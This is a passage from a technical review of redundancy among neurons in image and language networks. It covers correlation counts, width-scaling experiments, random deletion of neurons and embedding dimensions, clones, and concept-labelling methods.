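Using fewer dimensions can improve a classifier's accuracy. BERT's accuracy on part-of-speech labelling rose from 95.7% with all dimensions to 96.2% with 792, perhaps because a classifier with fewer inputs is less likely to overfit. Such a gain could hide a small loss of information.

It is also unclear whether the clustering was necessary, because Dalvi and colleagues do not report how well a random subset of the same size would have done. They kept an average of 1,488 of BERT's 9,984 dimensions (768 at each of 13 stages). A random selection of that size would include about 88% of the 768 dimensions at one or more stages. If a dimension is similar across stages, such a subset might work nearly as well as one chosen by clustering. Randomly chosen neurons often performed about as well as selected ones in *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neurons' activations to detect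 false answers from language models.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) still cites the study's original figures. It credits the study with finding that about 85% of neurons are "functionally redundant", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. It also cites the result that at least 92% can be removed for a particular task. That result comes from selecting dimensions for each task while allowing a small loss of accuracy, not from clustering XLNet's dimensions.

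### Feed-forward neurons in recent language models

Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward block with its own hidden layer. Unlike the dimensions of the hidden state, the neurons in this layer do not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted redundant pairs of neurons in Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. They treated two neurons in the same layer as redundant if the absolute correlation between their activations was above 0.8. The activations came from the first, middle and last layers on a set of yes-or-no questions. They repeated the count after quantisation, which rounds the weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits.

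| Model | Correlated pairs at 16 bits (full precision) | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 | 23,315 |

Llama-2-7B has 11,008 feed-forward neurons in each layer, which makes about 182 million pairs of neurons within the same layer across the three layers. At full precision, only about one in 8,400 of these pairs was highly correlated.

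The number of neurons with a near-copy is harder to determine because it depends on how the pairs are grouped. A single group of 209 neurons, all highly correlated with one another, would contain 21,736 pairs, slightly more than the total for Llama-2-7B. But if the pairs were spread out, 21,644 would be enough to give each of the 33,024 neurons a highly correlated partner. The share with a near-copy could therefore be less than 1% or close to 100%.

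Phi-2 had about 42 times as many correlated pairs as Llama-2-7B. Barely active neurons may explain part of the difference. In Phi-2's first layer, 21.5% of neurons always had activations between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 0.05% in Llama-2-7B. Since Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale of activations, these neurons can be highly correlated even if they contribute almost nothing. Singh and Sajjad do not report how many of the correlated pairs involve such neurons.

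Quantisation was expected to create duplicate neurons, since rounding can give different weights the same value. The number of correlated neuron pairs rose by 8% to 11% in Llama-2-7B but fell by 14% to 17% in Phi-2. The rounding that Yvinec and colleagues applied to image networks made many filters identical, but these counts suggest that ordinary quantisation of a language model need not make activations more similar.

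### Larger and wider models

The evidence on weights suggested that wider layers often contain more copies. For activations in language models, the effect of size is less clear.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, re-examined whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons. They compared language models from four families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on roughly 10 million tokens of text. They matched two feed-forward neurons from different models if each was the neuron in its own model that correlated most strongly with the other.

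The number of matches grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore produces 1.4 to 1.6 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by 19% to 29%. Untrained models had few matches and showed no consistent trend with size.

An increase in copies could contribute to this decline. If one model has two near-copies of a neuron and the other has only one counterpart, that counterpart can match only one copy, leaving the other unmatched. Li and colleagues described the same problem using an example with six face neurons in one network and five in the other. But Dravid and colleagues attribute the decline to superposition. In their account, larger models give more features their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons grows even faster. They also found that matched neurons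 became more selective in larger models while unmatched ones did not. This favours their explanation, because unmatched copies of selective neurons should be selective too.

Linear redundancy may increase with width even if copies do not. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, studied how many directions the activations in feed-forward layers effectively use. They applied two measures to models of the LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT families. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the measures are

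hard rank = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²  and  soft rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The hard and soft ranks both equal n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. If it is uneven, the hard rank depends mainly on the strongest directions, while the soft rank gives more weight to the weaker ones. For example, if one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the hard rank is about 4 and the soft rank is 20. If 400 directions share the other half instead, the hard rank is still about 4, but the soft rank doubles to 40.

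Jha and Reagen found a similar pattern in language models. As the feed-forward layers became wider, the soft rank grew steadily, following a power law, while the hard rank grew more slowly and less predictably. The extra neurons mostly added weak directions. Casper and colleagues define linear redundancy by counting the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, and under that definition many of these neurons could be redundant. But the weak directions may still matter to the model's output, since variance does not measure importance.

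### Correlation and expendability

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, examined whether feed-forward neurons that draw on the same source become redundant. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they identified "supernodes", the 1% of neurons whose removal would increase the loss most, as estimated from activations and gradients. They then selected the 10% of neurons in the next layer that read most strongly from the hidden-state dimensions that the supernodes mainly write to.

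These neurons depended on the same dimensions but were not copies of one another. When the researchers removed the shared dimensions from the next layer's input, the selected neurons' activations changed 1.94 times as much as those of random neurons. But the correlation among the selected neurons was only 1.06 times that among random neurons on average, and 1.21 times in late layers. If random neurons correlated at 0.1, for example, a factor of 1.21 would mean a correlation of about 0.12.

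The low correlations did not show whether the model could do without these neurons. When Cherilyn and Safaai deleted half of all feed-forward neurons while protecting the supernodes, deleting the selected neurons first gave slightly better results than choosing by estimated importance alone. When they deleted 70%, starting with the selected neurons raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, to 1,221, compared with 629 when choosing by importance alone. Both versions were badly damaged, since the intact model had a perplexity of 6.2.

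Neurons in different layers can also compensate for one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them barely harms the prediction, but removing several together can seriously disrupt it.

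## Experiments that widen networks or delete neurons at random

Researchers test whether a network needs its neurons by training the same network at several widths, or by deleting neurons and checking what changes. These tests are more direct than measuring correlations between neurons, which do not show whether the neurons are needed.

### Measuring networks of different widths

Casper and colleagues trained image networks with a quarter, half, one, two and four times the usual number of neurons in every layer. They used AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. They lacked the hardware to train Inception-v3 at the two largest widths, so they also widened just one of its layers. They also trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons at normal width, on artificial data. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks became wider.

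To measure prunability, the researchers deleted neurons at random, without retraining, and recorded how many test examples kept the same predicted label. They estimated what share of neurons they could delete before 20% of the labels changed. For example, if deleting 30% of the neurons changes 15% of the labels and deleting 40% changes 25%, the estimate is 35%. They repeated this with three random draws and kept the highest estimate. Choosing the neurons carefully could allow more deletions, but finding the largest set that can be deleted is computationally infeasible in a large network.

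The redundancy measure is the count based on the principal components that explain 95% of a layer's variance, averaged over all layers. In convolutional layers, this measure treats each filter as one neuron and its outputs at different positions in an image as separate examples, whereas the prunability measure treats every position in a filter's output as a separate neuron. Deleting 30% of these positions at random leaves each filter working over most of the image, so a high prunability score does not mean that the network could lose 30% of its filters.

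### Growth faster than width

Casper and colleagues summarise each trend by its gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant neurons grows when the width doubles. A gain above 2 means that these neurons make up a growing share of the network. For example, if 200 of a network's 1,000 neurons are prunable and the gain is 3, then doubling the width to 2,000 neurons raises the number of prunable neurons to 600 and their share from 20% to 30%. The number of neurons that are not prunable also rises, from 800 to 1,400, so most of the added neurons are not prunable.

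The gain exceeded 2 for both measures in all cases except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels. On ImageNet, the number of prunable neurons grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant neurons grew at roughly the same rate as the network. Trends also differed between layers, with no consistent relationship to depth. When the researchers widened a single layer of Inception-v3, only that layer gained prunable and redundant neurons.

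For comparison, Casper and colleagues argue that an untrained network should have a gain of 2 on both measures. For prunability, they reason that every neuron contributes equally on average, so deleting a given share of them does the same damage at any width. Their argument for redundancy is weaker, because it assumes that the activations of neurons with random weights are uncorrelated. If 20 neurons with no activation function receive the same ten inputs, their activations span at most ten directions, so at least ten neurons are redundant. With 40 neurons, at least 30 are redundant. If exactly ten and 30 are redundant, the gain is 3 without any training. Some of the growth in redundancy may therefore come from the limited variety of the data.

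### Labels, initial weights and regularisation

Redundant neurons also multiplied in networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised. AlexNets and ResNet-56s of normal width or more fitted at least 99% of these labels, and the gain in redundancy was still above 2. A growing share of redundant neurons is therefore not evidence that a network has learned something that generalises to new data.

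The scale of the initial weights affected whether widening a network mainly increased its tolerance to random deletion or the correlations between its neurons. Casper and colleagues compared sets of AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their initial weights. In one set, the wider networks tolerated random deletion much better than the narrow ones, while correlations between neurons in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. In another, tolerance improved much less with width and correlations rose much more. Drawing the initial weights from a uniform instead of a normal distribution made little difference.

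The small networks trained on artificial data are easier to compare with the theory of condensation. When the data had 10,000 input dimensions, the smallest initial weights produced the most redundancy, as the theory would suggest, but with ten input dimensions the scale of the initial weights hardly affected redundancy.

Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on shifted or flipped copies of the images) had only modest effects on the trends in AlexNet, even in combination. Changing the learning rate and batch size had no visible effect. But the researchers multiplied both by the same factor, which keeps the noise in the gradients about the same because it depends roughly on the ratio between them. Their result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that high learning rates leave fewer independent neurons.

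### Random subsets of the last hidden layer

Doimo and colleagues deleted neurons only from the last hidden layer, which connects to the output through a single set of weights. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, set all other activations in the layer to zero and left every weight unchanged. They tested 500 random subsets of each size.

Small subsets did badly, and their test error fell steeply as the researchers added neurons. Above a critical size, the error fell more slowly, and a random subset did about as well as a separately trained network whose last layer had the same width. Doimo and colleagues call a subset above this size a clone. They identify it by three signs:

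- **Near-zero training error.** The subset alone classifies almost all of the training images correctly.
- **Near-perfect reconstruction.** Weighted sums of the subset's activations reproduce the activations of the whole layer. The measure is R², the share of the variance that the reconstruction explains, which must be close to 1.
- **Uncorrelated residuals.** A residual is the difference between a neuron's actual and reconstructed activation. If the subset lacked some feature, many neurons' residuals would rise and fall together with it. In a clone, the residuals of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated, so they look like independent noise.

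The first task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The intrinsic dimension is an estimate of the number of coordinates needed to describe the layer's activations.

| Task | Neurons in last hidden layer | Critical size | Clones that fit in the layer | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | 50 | about 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | about 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | about 5 | 14 |

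These sizes are not sharp boundaries. When Doimo and colleagues followed a network through training on CIFAR-100, they put the size of a clone at 128 or 256 neurons. The critical size also depends on the architecture, and was about 350 in a DenseNet-40, another convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

Since the subsets are random, almost any 100 neurons in a layer with five clones would serve as a clone, so a clone has no fixed members. The neurons also don't need to be alike. Suppose that every neuron's activation is a random weighted sum of the same 12 independent quantities, plus a little noise. A hundred neurons are more than enough to recover the 12 quantities and reconstruct the other neurons, except for the noise, yet the average absolute correlation between two neurons is only about 0.24. By Casper and colleagues' measure, 500 of 512 such neurons would also be redundant, since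 12 components explain nearly all the variance.

Doimo and colleagues write that surplus neurons copy features the layer already contains. Their experiments support this in that the layer contains the same information many times over, but they did not look for pairs of neurons with similar activations.

### When clones form

In a Wide-ResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, clones formed in two phases. During the first 160 passes through the data, the correlations between residuals gradually fell. By the end of this phase, the whole network fitted its training set perfectly, but subsets of its neurons still made mistakes. Over the next 20 passes, the training error of subsets of 128 and 256 neurons fell to zero, while that of 64-neuron subsets levelled off. The network's test error also fell slightly in this phase, then stopped falling.

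Without weight decay, the same network did not develop clones. The error of its subsets did not follow the slower decline seen in clones, and the correlations between residuals stayed high throughout training. A DenseNet-40 gave similar results. Similarly, in the four-point experiment by Xu, Lin and colleagues, neurons condensed only with weight decay. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, keeps both weight decay and zero training error as conditions for clones.

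Clones also depend on the width of the rest of the network. Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow Wide-ResNet-28, and the test error barely changed. They also fixed the last layer of a DenseNet-40 at 128 neurons and widened the layers before it. The critical size dropped from about 350 neurons to about 16. Sixteen random neurons could fit the training set almost perfectly and explained 91% of the variance in the layer. A narrow layer can therefore be highly redundant if the layers that feed it are wide.

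No clones appeared in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even when the last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number. Half of those neurons could not reconstruct the rest well enough, and the correlations between residuals did not fall during training. Doimo and colleagues attribute the absence of clones to the training error, which was still about 8%.

The explanation is plausible, since the CIFAR networks had no clones either until they fitted their training data. But the ImageNet networks also had weaker weight decay, 0.00004 compared with 0.0005 for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may have contributed, because clones also need weight decay. Training an ImageNet network to zero error, with and without stronger weight decay, would separate the two explanations.

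### Averaging as an explanation of why width helps

Clones may explain why surplus neurons do not harm wide networks. When n estimates of the same quantity have independent errors, the errors partly cancel in the average, so its typical error is 1/√n times that of a single estimate. The number of clones in a layer is proportional to its width W, so if their errors are independent, the noise in the network's output should shrink as 1/√W.

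Doimo and colleagues found the same rate of decline in the test error, both for random subsets and for whole networks of different widths. Above the critical size, the error with w neurons was approximately

E(w) = E∞ + c/√w

where c is a constant and E∞ is the error of an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. If 100 neurons give an error 1 percentage point above the ensemble's, 400 neurons give an error 0.5 points above it. The ensembles mostly consisted of 20 networks of the greatest width.

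An earlier study, *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (Geiger, Jacot and colleagues, 2019), had linked width to averaging. The researchers trained networks of many sizes to tell odd from even digits. Networks that start from different random weights produce slightly different outputs, and these differences shrink as the networks get wider. When the researchers averaged the outputs of 20 networks, the test error was nearly the same at every width large enough to fit the training data. Most of the benefit of extra width therefore came from smaller random differences, which averaging can also reduce.

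*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that these differences shrink at the same rate whether the weights move far during training or stay close to their initial values. Averaging several networks improved performance in both cases. The explanation is therefore not limited to networks whose neurons condense.

However, classification error need not fall at the same rate as the noise. Geiger and colleagues argue that the extra error is proportional to the square of the noise. Noise shifts the boundary between two classes. If the boundary is nearly ideal, the examples next to it are almost equally likely to belong to either class, so putting them on the wrong side adds little error. A shift twice as large affects twice as many examples and doubles the average error each one adds, so the extra error is four times as large.

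When Geiger and colleagues averaged n networks, the extra error fell roughly as 1/n, which fits this argument. By the same rule, if the noise shrinks as 1/√W, the extra error should shrink as 1/W. Quadrupling the width should then cut the extra error to a quarter, but in Doimo and colleagues' networks it only halved. Doimo and colleagues point out that Geiger and colleagues trained without weight decay, momentum or data augmentation, but this does not explain why the extra error should fall in proportion to the noise. The observed rate suggests averaging but does not prove it.

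A random subset can also benefit from averaging when the neurons are all different. Suppose that, on some image, each neuron in a very wide layer adds 1 point to the correct label's lead on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between neurons. Random subsets of 100 neurons give an average lead of 100 points with a standard deviation of 50, while subsets of 400 give an average of 400 with a standard deviation of 100. The average lead therefore rises from two to four standard deviations above zero, because the relative noise in a random sample also shrinks as 1/√w.

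This sampling effect alone does not explain the results, because the networks trained without weight decay or on ImageNet did not follow the same law. But it means the law is poor evidence of copies. The evidence for repeated information comes mainly from the reconstruction of the layer and the uncorrelated residuals.

### Random subsets with a new classifier

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that a random subset of a layer's neurons can work nearly as well as the whole layer on a new task. The researchers kept a random 20% (about 410 of 2,048) of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on these neurons to label CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer.

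In diffused redundancy, information is spread over the layer rather than held in a few special neurons. It is measured as the largest share of neurons that one can leave out at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full layer's performance. If 20% of the neurons are enough to keep 95% of the accuracy, the diffused redundancy at that level is 0.8. The result depends on the task, the network and the chosen level of performance.

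Narrower layers had less diffused redundancy. In a ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, a classifier needed about 90% of them. Training with dropout, or with a penalty on correlations between neurons, had almost no effect on diffused redundancy. Casper and colleagues also found that dropout had only a modest effect.

A small average drop in accuracy can hide larger drops for some classes. Using fewer neurons reduced accuracy mainly in a few classes. A subset of neurons that performs almost as well on average as the full set may therefore lack information that those classes require.

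### Why the studies disagree

The findings on ImageNet seem to conflict. Casper and colleagues found redundancy in networks trained on it, as did the work on diffused redundancy, but Doimo and colleagues found no clones. The tests differ greatly in what they require:

| Study | Test | Requirement | Result for ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, prunability | delete random neurons, without retraining | 80% of labels unchanged | prunable neurons grew much faster than width |
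| Casper and colleagues, redundancy | count principal components | 95% of variance explained | redundant neurons grew about as fast as width |
| Doimo and colleagues | keep a random subset of the last hidden layer, without retraining | near-zero training error, near-perfect reconstruction, uncorrelated residuals | no clones |
| *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* | keep a random subset of the last hidden layer and train a new classifier | accuracy close to that of the full layer | 20% of neurons were enough for CIFAR-10 |

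Much of the conflict comes from how the tests treat small differences. Suppose a subset's reconstruction misses 1% of the variance in a layer, and this remainder is a single pattern shared by all the neurons. The remainder does not affect Casper and colleagues' redundancy measure, under which 5% of the variance can go unexplained. But the residuals are almost perfectly correlated, so the subset is not a clone in Doimo and colleagues' sense. The missing 1% could matter a great deal if the network uses it to distinguish similar dog breeds.

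Casper and colleagues mainly measured how fast redundancy grows with width, and on ImageNet it grew at about the rate they expect of an untrained network. Doimo and colleagues instead asked whether a layer contains several complete versions of its own information. A layer could have thousands of neurons that Casper and colleagues would count as redundant without containing several such versions.

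The work by Doimo and colleagues differs from the work on diffused redundancy mostly in the task. A linear classifier needs at most nine directions in the activations to choose between ten classes, but can need up to 999 to choose between 1,000. A random subset of neurons can therefore contain everything needed for CIFAR-10 but lack much of what ImageNet requires. As in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the new classifier also learns its own weights, which can make up for missing neurons.

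The disagreement over regularisation is harder to settle. Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had only a modest effect on how redundancy grew with width, but Doimo and colleagues found no clones without it. These findings could both be true if weight decay leaves the number of strong directions almost unchanged but removes the weak, shared patterns that prevent subsets from being clones.

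Training time may also have mattered. Casper and colleagues chose the version of each AlexNet that did best on a separate set of images, and that version may predate a perfect fit to the training data. In Doimo and colleagues' networks, clones appeared only after the network fit its training data perfectly. If Casper and colleagues' AlexNets stopped earlier, weight decay had too little time to produce clones in them. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own networks, so the size of each effect is unknown.

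### Text embeddings

Recent experiments extend random deletion to larger models. A text encoder is a language model that turns a passage into a vector, called an embedding, so that a search engine can find passages with similar vectors. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. The encoders' embeddings had between 384 and 4,096 dimensions.

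Researchers removed half of each encoder's dimensions at random and repeated this ten times. The encoders kept at least 94% of their original performance in 11 of the 12 combinations of encoder and task type. The exception was Contriever, which kept 87% on retrieval. The largest encoder, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its performance even when they removed the last 90% of its dimensions.

Takeshita and colleagues found little evidence that correlation between dimensions explains how well half-sized embeddings perform. They trained two encoders further, which reduced the average correlation, and tested half-sized embeddings during this training. Performance relative to the full embeddings hardly changed. However, in the encoder whose results they show in most detail, the average correlation varied only between about 0.09 and 0.095, which is too small a change to reveal much about its effect. A low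 average correlation also does not rule out linear redundancy.

They propose instead that many dimensions make the embeddings worse. When they removed one dimension at a time from the encoder E5-large, the average classification score improved for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions. If random deletion removes helpful and harmful dimensions together, their effects could largely cancel out. But almost all the scores were between 0.7140 and 0.7146, differences so small that many dimensions could look harmful by chance.

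The researchers also point out that more than 20% of the dimensions in another encoder, MPNet, were harmful on five of 13 retrieval data sets. Chance could produce a similar overlap. If each dimension independently had a 40% chance of looking harmful on each data set, about 22% would look harmful on exactly five. But removing only the harmful dimensions improved one encoder, Sentence-T5, so some of the effect may be real.

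A simpler explanation may be that retrieval scores each passage by adding up contributions from every embedding dimension. When the sum has many terms, a random half of them often still gives the same passage the highest score, just as a random subset of neurons can still give the same label the highest score. This can happen even if no dimension duplicates another or harms retrieval.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) treats tolerance of this kind as evidence of redundancy. It reports that instruction-following encoders lost little performance on classification and clustering when only the first several dimensions were kept, but E5-large lost about 13 points on classification when cut to 128 of its 1,024 dimensions. On retrieval and sentence similarity, the performance of all the encoders declined steadily as the embeddings became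 shorter. As with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the number of surplus dimensions depends on how much detail the task requires.

### Language models that generate text

Information about a task can also be spread widely over the neurons of a generative language model. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7B by how well they indicate a language skill, divided the ranking into 5,504 sets of 64 neurons, and built a simple classifier on each set. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even classifiers built on the lowest-ranked neurons did better than random guessing. This shows that many different neurons contain usable information, but not that the model itself could replace one set with another.

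Takeshita and colleagues tested the models' own outputs by removing the first or last half of the final hidden state, rather than a random half, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They also removed the matching output weights and did not retrain the models. The three tests below are multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). All scores are percentages, and the table lists both results where the two halves differed.

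| Model | Test | Full hidden state | Half of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.1 | 58.0 and 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD 2.0 | 51.87 | 50.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 76.4 | 0.9 and 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SQuAD 2.0 | 50.12 | 50.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 76.6 | 4.5 and 1.1 |

Both models kept more than 80% of their performance on three of six tasks, including MMLU and SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD result is weak evidence, however, because 50.07% of the questions in the standard development set have no answer in the passage. A model that never gives an answer therefore scores 50.07%, exactly the score that all the halved models got.

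The multiple-choice result is more informative, since guessing among four options would give about 25%. But a model only has to rank the correct option first, whereas a mathematics problem requires a long series of correct words and numbers. If a damaged model had a 97% chance of getting each of 100 necessary words right, it would complete the solution only about 5% of the time. Half of the hidden state can therefore be nearly enough to answer a multiple-choice question but far too little to write out a solution.

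## Neurons that respond to the same concept, and what happens when they are removed

Two neurons can encode the same concept even if their weights and activations differ, so measures of numerical similarity can miss this redundancy. Researchers look for it directly by labelling or describing each neuron and counting how many share a description. They then delete neurons to test whether the network relied on them.

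### Several neurons with one label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a widely used way to label the neurons of an image network. They assembled a data set called Broden, in which most images come with outlines of the colours, materials, parts and objects they contain. It covers 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, in this case a convolutional filter, they find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compare the region above that level, M, with the region marked for a concept, L:

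IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This score, intersection over union, is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one, with each area summed over all images before dividing. The neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. If a layer has 100 detectors for 60 distinct concepts, 40 neurons repeat a label that another neuron already has.

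The threshold is lenient. If both regions cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 is enough. Two neurons can also share a label without ever highlighting the same pixels. For example, one might respond to dogs' heads and the other to their paws, each covering a tenth of the area marked "dog". Both would score 0.1 for that concept.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes what neurons respond to in an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Human raters could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to object parts, 12 to colours and 8 to materials. In the second layer, 45 neurons responded to colours. If these were labelled with the 11 colour names in the Broden dataset, at least 34 would repeat a name, however much their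 preferred shades differed. The number of shared labels therefore depends partly on how coarse the vocabulary is.

Widening a layer increases the number of distinct concepts its neurons detect only up to a point. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, both the number of detectors and the number of distinct concepts rose, while accuracy hardly changed. The number of distinct concepts did not rise significantly further with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, so most of the additional neurons must have repeated existing labels or had none. A neuron without a label is not necessarily surplus, because it may respond to something that Broden does not label.

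Neurons with the same label often differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for the same object varied in appearance within a single network. In a ResNet-152, the number of detectors for an object correlated only weakly (0.08) with how accurately they matched it, so concepts with many detectors were not detected noticeably better. When they retrained an ImageNet network to recognise scenes, one dog detector began detecting horses and another began detecting cows. Two exact copies with the same outgoing weights would normally have changed in the same way.

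Labels also depend on the choice of axes. A random rotation of the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts by 80%, although the next layer's weights could undo the rotation exactly. The number of labels therefore does not measure how much information a layer contains.

### Near-matches in molecules, films and text

A graph neural network processes nodes joined by links, and each of its neurons has a separate activation for every node. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained such a network to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, with atoms as the nodes. For each neuron, they searched for the logical formula that best matched the atoms on which it was active. They built the formulas from simple conditions, such as being a carbon atom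 or next to an oxygen atom.

At least three neurons acted more or less as detectors of NO₂, a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms that often indicates a mutagen. The formulas for these neurons differed slightly, which suggests that the neurons were not exact copies. Xuanyuan and colleagues also note that neurons with similar concepts can have activations of very different sizes, but this is weaker evidence because copies can differ in scale. The researchers attribute the overlap to the training method, which does not require neurons to differ.

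Small differences between such neurons can matter. Another of their networks classified graphs as action or romance, where each graph linked actors who had appeared in films together. Neuron 21 was active on actors with at most seven links and strongly favoured action, while neuron 12 was active on actors with at most five and strongly favoured romance. Suppose that each has an activation of 1 when active, and that neuron 21 adds 1 to the score for action while neuron 12 subtracts 1. Their effects cancel for actors with up to five links and leave a score of 1 for actors with six or seven. The pair therefore distinguishes actors with six or seven links from all others, which neither neuron does alone, and merging the two as copies would lose that distinction.

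*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated the comparison for language models. Its program starts from the 20 passages that activate a neuron most. It cuts each passage down to the words needed to keep at least half of the activation, then replaces important words with likely substitutes to find out which of these also activate the neuron. The result is a graph of the tokens on which the neuron fires and the context tokens it requires. Two neurons count as similar if their graphs share more than 90% of the activating tokens and more than 90% of the context tokens.

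In a six-layer model with 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, this method found 60 similar pairs. They involve at most 120 of the model's 18,432 neurons, or about 0.7%. The neurons in one pair had identical graphs but could not be merged because they were in different layers, 1 and 4.

The true share of neurons with the same meaning could be higher or lower. The comparison requires matching tokens, so it would miss two neurons that respond to the same idea in different words. It also covers only strong activations, and neurons with identical graphs could behave differently on other text. The graphs predicted firing well in the first layer, where their F1 score (which penalises both missed and false firings) was 0.68, but the score fell to 0.37 in the last layer. The model's activation function also discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which may reduce overlap. Foote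 and colleagues suggest that superposition or dropout may cause the similar pairs, but they did not test either.

### SemanticLens

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) measure how close neurons are in meaning, whereas a list of labels treats two concepts as either the same or different. They collect the images (typically 30) that activate a neuron most and crop them to the parts that matter for the activation. They pass the crops through a second model, such as CLIP, trained on captioned images to give similar vectors to similar content. The average of these vectors, ϑ, represents the neuron's meaning.

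The semantic redundancy of a set of m neurons is each neuron's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, averaged over the set:

R = (1/m) Σₖ maxⱼ≠ₖ cos(ϑₖ, ϑⱼ)

A score near 1 means that almost every neuron has a close neighbour in meaning, but it does not show how many neurons the layer could lose. Suppose four neurons form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The score is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if all four neurons had a similarity of 0.9 to one another, although the set would then have one main meaning instead of two.

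Wider layers also tend to score higher because they are more crowded. If the vectors of eight neurons are evenly spaced around a circle, each is 45° from its nearest neighbour and the score is 0.71. With 16 neurons, the angle is 22.5° and the score is 0.92, even though the vectors are still as spread out as possible. Real vectors have many more dimensions, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

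In networks trained on ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found more semantic redundancy in larger and wider models such as ResNet-101. Neurons in the narrower ResNet-18 more often responded to several unrelated concepts. This agrees with the weight measurements, in which wider networks had more near-copies of neurons, but part of the difference could arise because narrower networks have too few neurons to represent each concept separately.

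Across eight training runs, dropout made the neurons of a VGG-13 more redundant in meaning and made each neuron's concept clearer. It had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. A penalty on the size of activations, which encourages most neurons to stay inactive, reduced redundancy. These results give some support to the view that dropout produces groups of similar neurons, though the effect depends on the architecture.

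In user studies with more than 200 participants, the computed measures of similarity, clarity and number of meanings per neuron correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. This is good evidence that the vectors capture what people see in the images, but the images don't show how the network uses a neuron.

### Similar meaning and different function

Dreyer and colleagues warn that neurons can be semantically redundant without being functionally redundant. For example, one neuron may detect zebra stripes and another the stripes of a striped boarfish. The two features are similar in meaning, but a network that must distinguish the animals may use them very differently. Replacing both neurons with a general stripe detector loses the information about which animal is present.

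A network may also have many neurons for one concept because its task requires many distinctions within that concept. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred neurons related to dogs in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. More than a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so these neurons may not be redundant if each responds to a different kind of coat or ear.

More training can turn a shared concept into specialised ones. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of which was trained more extensively and was more accurate. The less trained version used a mop-like concept for both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat. The better-trained version had a concept specific to the breed. Two specialised neurons can be similar in meaning and still let the network make a distinction that a single shared neuron would not.

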